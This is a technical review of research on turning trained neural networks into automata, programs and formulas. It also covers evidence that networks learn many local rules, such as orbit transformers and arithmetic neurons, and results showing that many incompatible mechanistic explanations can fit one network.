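Researchers have extracted automata from recurrent networks since the 1990s. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden activation into equal intervals and treated each resulting box as one state of the automaton. Their networks had eight hidden activations, so two intervals per activation gives 256 boxes. With 50 activations, the same division gives about 10¹⁵. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, ran this method for 1,000 seconds on each of their networks, which had 50 or more activations. It never finished, and the incomplete automata often had over 60,000 states.

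One method for extracting automata from networks uses L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987. L* builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question: whether a given string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, L* also needs a string that the automaton misclassifies. A researcher can easily answer the first kind of question by running the network on the string, but the second is hard because there are infinitely many strings to check.

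Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, rougher automaton from the hidden states, which initially puts them all in one group. They compare the two automata until they find a conflict, then run the network on the strings involved. If L*'s automaton misclassified a string, that string becomes its next counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, the method splits one of its groups. The process stops when the two automata agree or time runs out. Agreement does not guarantee that either automaton matches the network, but every counterexample is a string that L*'s automaton classified differently from the network.

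The networks were trained in the ordinary way, and only those with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy on a separate set of strings were kept. The method found the correct automaton for each of seven simple languages often used as a benchmark, taking under two seconds each time. It also recovered the exact language from 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated languages.

It also exposed networks that had learned something other than the intended rule. One network correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings as valid or invalid email addresses. Within seconds, the extraction found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. L* stalled at an automaton with 134 states, which classified the training strings barely better than guessing. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent this network's behavior. A perfect test score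 is therefore weak evidence that a network contains a short program.

Even a correct automaton can be an unwieldy way to state a law. An automaton that stores its latest input, a whole number between 0 and 99, needs 100 states and a table of 10,000 entries, but the formula "new state = input" can replace the whole table.

### From hidden states to Python

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the step of turning a table of states into formulas. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), trains a recurrent network on examples of a task and turns the trained network into a Python program.

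MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. Each candidate combines two small networks: f updates the hidden state, and g turns the hidden state into an output. Five whole numbers describe a design: the number of activations in the hidden state, and the width and depth of f and g. This allows about 75 million designs, which MIPS ranks by simplicity. For each design it tries, it trains five networks from different random starting points. It moves toward more complex designs until one network gets every answer right on a batch of 65,536 test examples, then searches back for the simplest design that still succeeds. The resulting size often makes sense for the task. For example, the smallest network that could output the number from k steps earlier had k + 1 activations in its hidden state, enough to hold the current number and the k before it.

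The weights of even a tiny network usually look random, because many sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour. Suppose a network keeps a running total in h, adds each input x to it, and outputs h. Another network could store −3 times the total, subtract 3x at every step, and output −h/3. The two give identical answers, so the training examples provide no reason to prefer the tidier one. For a hidden state with several activations and a linear update, $h_i = Wh_{i-1} + Vx_i + b$, the same freedom applies to any invertible matrix A:

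$$h \to Ah, \quad W \to AWA^{-1}, \quad V \to AV, \quad b \to Ab, \quad U \to UA^{-1}$$

where U holds the weights through which g reads the hidden state. Each A cancels against an A⁻¹, so the outputs stay the same. MIPS can therefore choose whichever version is easiest to read. It does this with five clean-up steps, or normalisers, always in the same order:

1. *Whitening* rescales the hidden state so that it varies equally in every direction. Its only purpose is to make the next step numerically stable.
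2. *Jordan normal form* makes W as nearly diagonal as possible. With a diagonal W, each activation updates independently of the others. Some matrices cannot take this form, including one that passes stored numbers along a chain, so the Jordan form also allows ones just above the diagonal.
3. *Toeplitz* uses some freedom that remains. Certain matrices with equal entries along each diagonal leave W unchanged but alter V, and MIPS picks one that makes the input enter in fewer places.
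4. *De-biasing* removes any part of the constant b that W would erase at the next step anyway, and adjusts g to compensate.
5. *Quantisation* rounds every weight that lies within 0.01 of a whole number.

For a network trained to add up the last five inputs, the normalisers made the extracted program much easier to read. Without them, MIPS produced a correct program that few people would recognise as a sum. It keeps five numbers, a to e, which start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0. At each step it replaces b with b − c − d − e + x + 480, changes the other four by similar rules, and outputs 483 − d. With the normalisers, the five numbers are simply the last five inputs. Each new input goes into a, the old a moves to b, and so on, and the output is a + b + c + d + e. If the input is a single 1 followed by zeros, both programs output 1 for five steps and then 0.

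### Reading clusters as numbers

A trained network's hidden states are slightly noisy, but they often form tight clusters. MIPS labels each cluster with either whole numbers or bits.

Suppose the hidden state is a single activation and its clusters lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and the largest number that divides all of them is 1.5. Subtracting an offset of 0.2 leaves 1.5, 3.0, 6.0 and 7.5, so MIPS decodes the clusters as the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5, even though 3 never occurred in the data. With several activations, the clusters form a slanted grid, or lattice, and MIPS applies the same idea to the areas or volumes of its cells. Real clusters are never perfectly spaced, so MIPS ignores remainders below a tolerance, tries many tolerances, and keeps the lattice that gives the shortest description of the data.

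The data determine the spacing but not where zero lies or which direction is positive, so MIPS's program for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus the result. Like the digit-adding network of Kim and colleagues, the program computes the correct answer using its own units.

To extract bits, MIPS looks for clusters whose number is a power of two. Four clusters can represent two bits, and the four possible bit pairs can be assigned to them in 24 ways. MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. This is feasible for eight clusters, which have 40,320 assignments, but not for sixteen, which have about 20 trillion.

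Once the clusters have labels, f and g become lookup tables, and MIPS searches for a formula for each. For bits, it can always write a long formula using "and", "or" and "not", but it looks for a shorter one. For whole numbers, it tries a linear formula first and then AI Feynman's brute-force search over formulas of up to six symbols. It then puts the formulas into a ready-made Python loop.

The network for adding two binary numbers had four clusters, which MIPS read as two bits. One is the output digit, and the other is the carry, c. For input digits x and y, the program computes

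$$\text{digit} = c \oplus x \oplus y, \qquad c_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c + x + y > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where ⊕ gives 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. This is column addition as children learn it, in base two. To add 3 (binary 11) and 1 (binary 01), the program starts from the right. The first column, 1 + 1, gives digit 0 and carry 1. The second, 1 + 0 plus the carry, again gives digit 0 and carry 1. The third contains only the carry, so the result is 100, or 4. Nobody had told the network to keep a carry.

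### What MIPS solved

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and counted a task as solved if the Python program got every answer right. MIPS solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model when they ran the comparison in January 2024, solved 30 from examples. Only MIPS solved 13 of the tasks, only GPT-4 Turbo solved 11, and neither solved 19. The comparison was uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo saw only a pair of ten-number lists and had three attempts, while MIPS's networks trained on thousands of examples at every step. Michaud and colleagues use it only to show that the two approaches succeed on different tasks.

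The figure of 32 out of 62 also excludes the tasks that Michaud and colleagues discarded because the networks failed to learn them, so it measures how often MIPS could extract a program from a network that already worked perfectly. MIPS still failed on nearly half of these networks, including some that look no harder than the ones it solved. The smallest network for addition in base three was almost the same size as the one for base two, but MIPS extracted only the binary version. It also recovered running totals modulo 3, but not modulo 4 to 8.

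The paper identifies two main reasons why MIPS fails. In some networks, noise puts a few wrong numbers in the lookup table. A person looking at the table for the difference between two absolute values could still guess the rule, but MIPS requires an exact match and finds nothing. Other networks use continuously varying numbers instead of discrete states, and MIPS cannot label these. This happened when the task was to report which digit had appeared most often so far.

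MIPS can recover a correct program that is hard to read. For the "and" of two bits, its program stored an extra bit and used a six-clause condition, where "x and y" would have been enough.

MIPS does not train its networks to be readable, apart from a small penalty on the weights in some cases. But it trains a new network for each task and picks the smallest one that works, so its success rate is probably a poor guide to how well it would work on networks trained for other purposes.

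### Proving that the adder is correct

A large advantage of a program over a network is that people can prove things about it. Michaud and colleagues translated their adder into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic theorem prover, and added by hand the statements the prover needed. The most important one describes what the carry must be before each pass through the loop. Dafny checked that this statement is true at the start and stays true after every pass. It then used this to prove that the program gives the same result as ordinary ten-bit addition for every pair of inputs.

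There are 1,048,576 such pairs, sixteen times as many as in one of MIPS's test batches. A computer could check them one by one, so at this size the proof is mainly a demonstration. For 64-bit numbers there are about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs, and a proof is the only practical way to cover them all.

The proof applies only to the extracted program. The network might still make a mistake on an untested pair, although running it on all the ten-bit pairs would settle that. A proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer, which is easy to write for addition but much harder for the tasks people usually give neural networks.

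### Transformers designed to be read

The methods above work on recurrent networks, but current language models are transformers, which do not carry a single hidden state from step to step. In a transformer, attention heads bring information to each position from earlier positions, and small networks then transform it. Each layer adds its results to a shared list of activations, so different quantities can overlap in the same numbers, which makes them hard to separate.

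Networks that began as programs are the easiest to turn back into programs. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers compute. A later tool called Tracr converts RASP programs into transformer weights, and several groups have since recovered programs from Tracr's networks. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) also recovered programs, from a small non-transformer network for the video game Breakout. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written the network's weights directly, without training. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the weights into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

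Only about 4 per cent of that network's weights were nonzero, whereas nearly all the weights are nonzero in a network trained in the usual way. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games of their own, Astra could tell from the weights where objects were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked. Exact recovery of a program from a written network is therefore little evidence that one can be recovered from a trained network.

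*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Discrete Transformer, which learns from examples but has a structure designed so that a program can be extracted from it. The model stores each quantity as a separate number, and each layer appends its results to the list of numbers instead of adding them to existing ones. Attention heads can only copy values from one position to another. Small networks, usually with two inputs each, do all the arithmetic. Early in training, each part can use a blend of possible inputs, but the training procedure gradually forces it to settle on particular ones.

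After training, Zhang and colleagues test whether each attention head copies from a fixed number of steps back or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent stretch. They use PySR to find formulas for the small networks, then work backwards from the output to assemble a program. For the task of deciding whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the program simplifies to

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$$

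which is exact for bits. On 24 whole-number tasks, the extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20. On binary addition they reached 99 per cent, where MIPS's program is exact. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average, to which MIPS does not apply.

Part of this success comes from the task setup. When a task requires memory, such as a running total, the model receives its earlier outputs as part of its input. It can then add the new number to the last total instead of storing a total in activations that someone must later decode. The designer also has to allow enough inputs for each operation. When the task depended on three bits together, small networks with two inputs failed and those with three succeeded.

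The design can even determine which law comes out. In a simulation of a spring, the model normally learned

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$$

where x is the input and y the output. When Zhang and colleagues hid the two most recent outputs, it learned

$$y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$$

instead. Substituting the first formula into itself gives the second, so both describe the same motion.

### Programs from ordinary transformers

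*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents the method that depends least on special training. They train small transformers of the same general type as GPT-2 on single tasks in the standard way. They can rewrite any such network as an equivalent program in a version of RASP, apart from one approximation, which replaces the steps that rescale activations between layers with simpler linear ones.

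The first version of the program is usually far too long to read, because it has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, the full program would have 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network. Huang and colleagues shorten the program by intervening on the network to find which parts matter and removing those that hardly affect its output. In practice they prune in stages and never write out all 16 million lines. Both networks ended up as the same kind of three-line program, which counts how often each letter occurs and outputs the one with the highest count.

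A program was accepted if it made the same predictions as the network on at least 90 per cent of test inputs. The results depended strongly on whether a network trained on strings of up to about 50 symbols still worked on strings of up to 150.

| Tasks | Network still worked on longer strings | Programs recovered | Network failed on longer strings | Programs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
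| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that networks that work on inputs longer than those in training often do so because they contain a short program. The test accounts for part of the contrast with networks that fail on longer inputs, because a program also had to match the network on the longer strings, including its mistakes. When they required a match only on strings of the training length, they could recover programs from some of the networks that had failed on longer strings. Others still yielded no short program, even at lengths where they gave the right answers.

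## The case that most networks hold many local rules and no single law

Huang and colleagues tried to turn transformers into programs, but found no short program for some that gave the right answers. Some researchers think this is typical. Training rewards a network only for accurate predictions, and a compact law is one way to make them. A large network has room for many narrow rules, each covering a small range of inputs, and together these can be almost as accurate as a compact law.

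Suppose a network has to square numbers between 0 and 1. It could use ten straight-line rules, one for each tenth of the range. Between 0.3 and 0.4, for example, the rule would be to multiply by 0.7 and subtract 0.12. The error never exceeds 0.0025, and with a hundred rules it never exceeds 0.000025. Many common networks build their functions from straight pieces like these. No single component of such a network computes a square, so a search of its components would find only the straight-line rules.

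The evidence for this view comes from a few closely studied networks, so the claim about most networks is an extrapolation.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict planetary orbits would learn Newton's laws by itself. Kepler could also predict where the planets would go, but Newton's laws explained why, and they applied to problems other than orbits.

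They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the transformer predicted a position by picking a bin for each coordinate, much as a language model picks the next word. The transformer had 109 million weights and was trained on 20 billion tokens, each a single coordinate. On held-out solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

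Vafa and colleagues then trained the transformer a little further, or fine-tuned it, to predict the gravitational force on a planet. They first gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran PySR on its predictions. The search had the variables it needed, which were the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r. Newton's law, in which force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², was well within the size limit of 20 nodes.

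They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five unrelated formulas. Two of them were

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F \propto \sin\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

The first formula omits the distance, and the second omits one of the masses. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues built an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true masses, positions and velocities and estimates a force from the two most similar examples it has. With the same settings, PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions on all five samples, so the search was capable of finding the law.

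Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Their method does not support this, because the five samples were random draws of 1,000 points from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. A more likely explanation is that no short formula fits the predictions well, so the search returned whichever poor formula best fit each draw. For instance, cos(cos(2.19m₁)) can only vary between 0.54 and 1, while the simulated orbits range from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the sun, which alone changes the true force by a factor of nearly 20,000. The experiment is still good evidence that the predictions follow no compact force law.

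The oracle also had an easier task. The transformer received only positions, which reveal little about a planet's mass because a planet is so much lighter than its star that its mass hardly affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, from whose motion both masses can be inferred. For that transformer, PySR returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which correctly grows with one mass and shrinks with distance but is still not Newton's law.

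All these formulas describe the outputs of a fine-tuned network. Nobody ran the search on the activations of the original transformer, which predicted orbits well. That transformer may have computed something close to the force, even though fine-tuning failed to use it. It may also have contained a different compact law, since Kepler's ellipses predict orbits without using force.

### The inductive bias probe

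Vafa and colleagues also designed a test, the *inductive bias probe*, that does not depend on finding a formula. It starts from a proposed *state*, the set of facts that should determine everything that happens next. For an orbit, these are the masses, relative positions and velocities. The probe measures whether a network relies on that state when it generalises from very little data.

Their simplest example is the lattice, in which a marker moves along a row of up to five positions. It starts at position 1, and each move is left, right or stay. "Right, stay" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so the two sequences have the same state. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move, then ran the probe as follows:

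1. Give every position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 sequences, each with the label of its final position.
3. Record the labels that the network predicts for other sequences.
4. Go back to the original network and repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

A network that generalises by position will always give the same label to two sequences that end in the same place. If they end in different places, their labels should agree only about half the time. The probe therefore has two measures, one for respecting state (R-IB) and one for distinguishing it (D-IB):

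$$\text{R-IB} = P(\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_j \mid \text{same state}), \qquad \text{D-IB} = 1 - P(\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_j \mid \text{different states})$$

where ŷᵢ and ŷⱼ are the predicted labels for two sequences. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both measures are necessary, because a network that gave every sequence the same label would respect state perfectly without distinguishing anything.

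They applied the same test to Othello, in which two players place tiles on a 64-square board. The networks saw only lists of moves, and different orders of moves can lead to the same board. The table gives the results for five kinds of network. The LSTM is a recurrent network, and Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also have a hidden state.

| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
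|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

Before fine-tuning, each network's top-rated move was legal at least 99 per cent of the time in both tasks, so a network can predict legal moves almost perfectly and still score quite low. The transformer did worst on the lattice, perhaps because it alone among the five carries no hidden state. Pre-training on Othello games did not improve its Othello scores. A transformer without that pre-training scored 0.708 and 0.843 after the same fine-tuning. The orbit transformer also did badly on a version of the probe for continuous quantities, often giving similar predictions for very different states.

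Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states by their legal next moves. On the lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, so a network that only has to predict legal moves does not need to distinguish them. To check, they computed D-IB separately for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. For the Othello transformer, it was 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed, and the other networks showed the same pattern. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

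A network can score low and still hold information about the board. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello transformer to tell which colour had more tiles, and it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a transformer without Othello training. Using the probe also requires someone to propose the state. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa describes the probe as a test bed for problems where the true model is already known. It can rule out a particular law, but not the possibility that the network follows a compact law nobody has proposed.

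### How another transformer came to encode the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit transformer failed because of its inductive biases, and they changed three of them.

The transformer represents each coordinate bin by a list of 768 numbers. These start out random, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues searched the trained transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released for a weighted sum of these numbers that gave the true coordinate. The best one had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network cannot compute a force without accurate distances. This evidence is not conclusive, because the transformer may store positions in a form that a weighted sum cannot read, and its predictions were extremely accurate. In small experiments, they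 also found that doubling the number of bins required a little over twice as much data to recover the coordinates equally well. To solve the problem, they dropped the bins and fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training. Without it, small errors built up as the network predicted from its own predictions, and planets fell into the sun or flew away. With a suitable amount of noise, the version without bins was more accurate than the one with bins at every amount of training data tested.

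The third change was to limit the transformer's context length, the number of past positions it could see. Liu and colleagues then searched the network for the force using *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to match a known quantity. The best probe for the force had an R² of about 0.999 with a context of two positions and about 0.9 with a context of 100. Probes for the quantities that define an ellipse, such as its length and width, showed the reverse pattern, with an R² of about 0.998 for the long context and 0.9 for the short one. The short-context transformer was therefore closer to Newton's description of orbits in terms of force, while the long-context one was closer to Kepler's description of them as ellipses.

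The short context leaves the network with little choice. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where the first two terms continue the motion in a straight line and aₜ is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that sees only two positions can hardly predict well without computing something close to the last term. The graph networks that recover force laws are similar in this respect, because their design also rules out most of the alternatives.

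The long context gave more accurate predictions, so someone who wanted only accuracy would have chosen the network that used ellipses. This fits the claim that accurate prediction alone does not lead to Newton's law. But it counts against the claim that a network without Newton's law has no compact law. An ellipse is also a compact law, and a search for a force formula would miss it.

Liu and colleagues used simpler simulations than the original ones, with one planet at a time, the same central mass throughout and a single time interval. They also acknowledge that they had to know what to probe for, and they did not extract a formula. A high R² also does not show that the network uses the force.

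Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be careful about this in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained a transformer of almost the same size on orbits, kept the bins, and added training targets such as the force and the angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Training on angular momentum improved the transformer's forecasts, even though the model did not use its angular-momentum readout to make them. But across their experiments, a more accurate physical readout did not always come with more reliable long forecasts.

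### Arithmetic from a collection of rules

For language models, the evidence comes from their activations. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two sizes of Llama 3 and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used short problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers small enough to be single tokens, and kept only the problems that the model solved.

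Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probability moved from the original answer, 158, towards the other problem's answer, 38. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the final position, where the small networks in the middle and later layers produce the answer. To test whether these components were enough, they replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. In the smaller Llama 3, the identified components accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer.

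They then examined the neurons, the individual activations inside those small networks. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for the model to get the answers right. Many followed simple rules. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), a follow-up, lists other kinds of rule, in which neurons respond to remainders, patterns of digits, or two equal numbers.

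Several rules together can identify an answer that no single rule can. For 226 − 68, a rule for results between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates, and a rule for results ending in 8 narrows them to 158, 168 and 178. A rule for results between 140 and 160 then leaves only 158. Each neuron in the model slightly raises the scores of some results, and the model picks the result with the highest total, so it can be right even when rules overlap and some are wrong.

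Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. They then switched off the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons whose rules matched a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for unrelated rules. In Pythia, the rules were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest stage of training the team examined, so the rules did not replace an earlier method.

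This is stronger evidence than the formulas from the orbit transformer, because the interventions show that the neurons matter. However, people chose the types of rule, and a neuron counted as a match if the overlap between the problems that activated it and those the rule covers was above 60 per cent. The models also received each number whole, which makes it hard to work digit by digit as children do, and Nikankin and colleagues say that models that receive single digits might work differently. The many narrow rules may also result from something simpler. If a model stores numbers in a regular arrangement, such as the helix that other researchers have proposed for addition, a neuron that responds to one part of it could look like a rule about ranges or remainders.

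### Formulas that hold near one point

If a network has many local rules, a search might still find them one at a time. Tan and colleagues suggest this for components that are too complex for a single formula. SymTorch includes a method for doing so, SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025. SLIME extends an older method, LIME, which explains a network's output for one input by making small changes to that input and fitting a weighted sum to the results. SLIME instead uses symbolic regression to fit a formula.

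Let f be the network and x* the input to explain. SLIME collects the real examples nearest to x* and generates artificial ones scattered around it. It then searches for the formula s that minimises

$$\sum_{\text{artificial}} e^{-\lVert x^* - z_i \rVert^2/\sigma^2}\,[f(z_i) - s(z_i)]^2 \; + \; M \sum_{\text{real}} [f(z_j) - s(z_j)]^2$$

The first sum is the error on the artificial examples, with less weight on distant ones. An example at distance σ from x* counts 37 per cent as much as one at x*, and an example at 2σ counts 2 per cent as much. The second sum is the error on the real examples, and M sets their weight. The number of real neighbours controls the size of the region, because by default the artificial examples spread out in proportion to them.

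Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME on eight standard datasets, six for classification and two for regression. They trained a small network on each dataset and used both methods to explain its output at five points. On the classification datasets, they measured how far each method's predicted probabilities were from the network's at the point being explained. SLIME was closer at 27 of the 30 points, LIME was closer at one, and they tied at two.

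The results are more mixed in the surrounding region, which that measure does not cover. On Adult, an income dataset, LIME had a lower average neighbourhood error by cross-entropy, one of the reported measures. At one Adult point, SLIME matched the network's probabilities almost exactly, but its neighbourhood error was 15.94, compared with 1.17 for LIME.

On the two datasets with numbers, SLIME had a higher local R² than LIME at all ten points. But SLIME's R² exceeded 0.5 at only three points and was negative at four, where predicting the local average would have been more accurate. LIME's R² was negative at nine points and fell as low as −74. A weighted sum fitted to the same neighbourhood should rarely do much worse than the local average. LIME ran with its default settings, so it probably fitted a different region from the one tested, and the comparison exaggerates the advantage of formulas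 over weighted sums.

A short formula around one point is therefore not guaranteed either. But local formulas may share parts. On a dataset of Californian house prices, three of the five formulas contain the ratio x₀/x₅, which in the dataset's usual order is income divided by the number of people per household. A term that recurs at distant points could belong to a rule that covers all of them.

### How to tell one law from many

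To test whether a network follows one law or many local rules, we can fit a formula in one region of inputs and check it against the network in another. If the network follows a single law, formulas fitted in different regions should have the same form and constants, and each should work in the other regions. If it follows many rules, each formula should fit well in its own region and fail elsewhere. If the formulas disagree and none fits well even in its own region, there may be no short rule, or the search may have had the wrong variables. The five samples from the orbit transformer all came from the same region, so they could not distinguish these cases. Running the search on Newton's law with random errors as large as the transformer's would also help show whether errors of that size are enough to keep the search from finding the law.

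The choice of variables matters because a search that uses only masses and distances will find no law in a network that represents orbits as ellipses. For the original orbit transformer, a researcher could probe the activations for the length and width of the ellipse, then change those activations and check whether the predicted orbit changes shape to match.

Switching off neurons is a less decisive test than shifting a quantity that all the rules are supposed to share. If switching off neurons causes errors in only one range of inputs, that range could have its own rule, but a single calculation spread over many neurons could produce the same pattern. In a model that adds, a researcher could instead find the change in activations that turns 20 into 21 and apply it to other numbers. If the answer goes up by one whatever the two numbers are, the model has a single rule for addition, but if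 each range of numbers needs a different change, it probably has many.

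## The case that a good fit proves little by itself

Some researchers argue that a network often allows many incompatible explanations that pass the same tests, so even a single short formula that fits the network in every region of inputs needs evidence beyond its fit. Most of their experiments concern circuits and probes, not symbolic regression, but a fitted formula is also an explanation that someone picked from many candidates because it fit.

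### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list the possible explanations and count how many passed their tests. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to state which logic gates the network uses, such as AND and OR, and which neurons act as those gates. They searched for explanations in two ways that researchers also use on larger networks.

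One way to explain a network starts with a *circuit*, a subset of its neurons and connections. Méloux and colleagues removed everything outside each possible circuit and checked whether what remained still computed XOR without errors. They found 85 that did. They then looked for logic gates inside each circuit, which requires dividing every neuron's range of activations into a 0 part and a 1 part. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. A dividing line at 0.3 makes the neuron an OR gate, while one at 0.7 makes it an AND gate. Méloux and colleagues accepted any set of gates that agreed with each other and with the activations. The average circuit had 536 such sets, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network.

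The other way starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that behave like its variables. It tests a match with the kind of swap described earlier for 3 + 5 and 7 + 2. The share of swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to neurons with perfect accuracy. These included matches for both algorithms, so even a test that intervenes on the network did not single out one explanation.

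Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm method. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

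These counts exaggerate how much the explanations differ. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 explanations. The first two differ only in the final gate, which takes its input from two neurons, P and Q. The gate is "not P" in one explanation and "Q and not P" in the other. These two gates have different outputs only when P and Q are both 0, and the earlier gates never produce that combination for any input. The two explanations would therefore disagree only if a researcher forced both neurons to 0, so one more intervention could decide between them. XOR also has only four possible inputs, and a task with more inputs would rule out more explanations.

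### Matching almost any algorithm to a network

Networks often spread a quantity over many neurons, so researchers usually transform a layer's activations before they look for an algorithm's variables. The transformation, called an *alignment map*, has to be reversible, so that after a swap they can turn the new numbers back into activations. Most researchers use linear maps, in which each new number is a weighted sum of activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that some map then matches any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

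- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text or digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one set of activations that would lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
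- The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these are reasonable in most practical cases. They prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if the arithmetic is exact.

The reason is roughly that a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so the map can identify the input and assign each variable the value it would have in the algorithm. After a swap, the reverse map can pick activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network contributes little more than a label for each input.

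Sutter and colleagues tried to train such a map, since a proof that one exists does not show that it can be found. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives the other something. For example, "Anna and Ben found a map. Ben gave it to" should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to pick the recipient. With a small reversible neural network as the map, the interchange accuracy reached 100 per cent on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The method can therefore produce a perfect match even when the fifth assumption is false.

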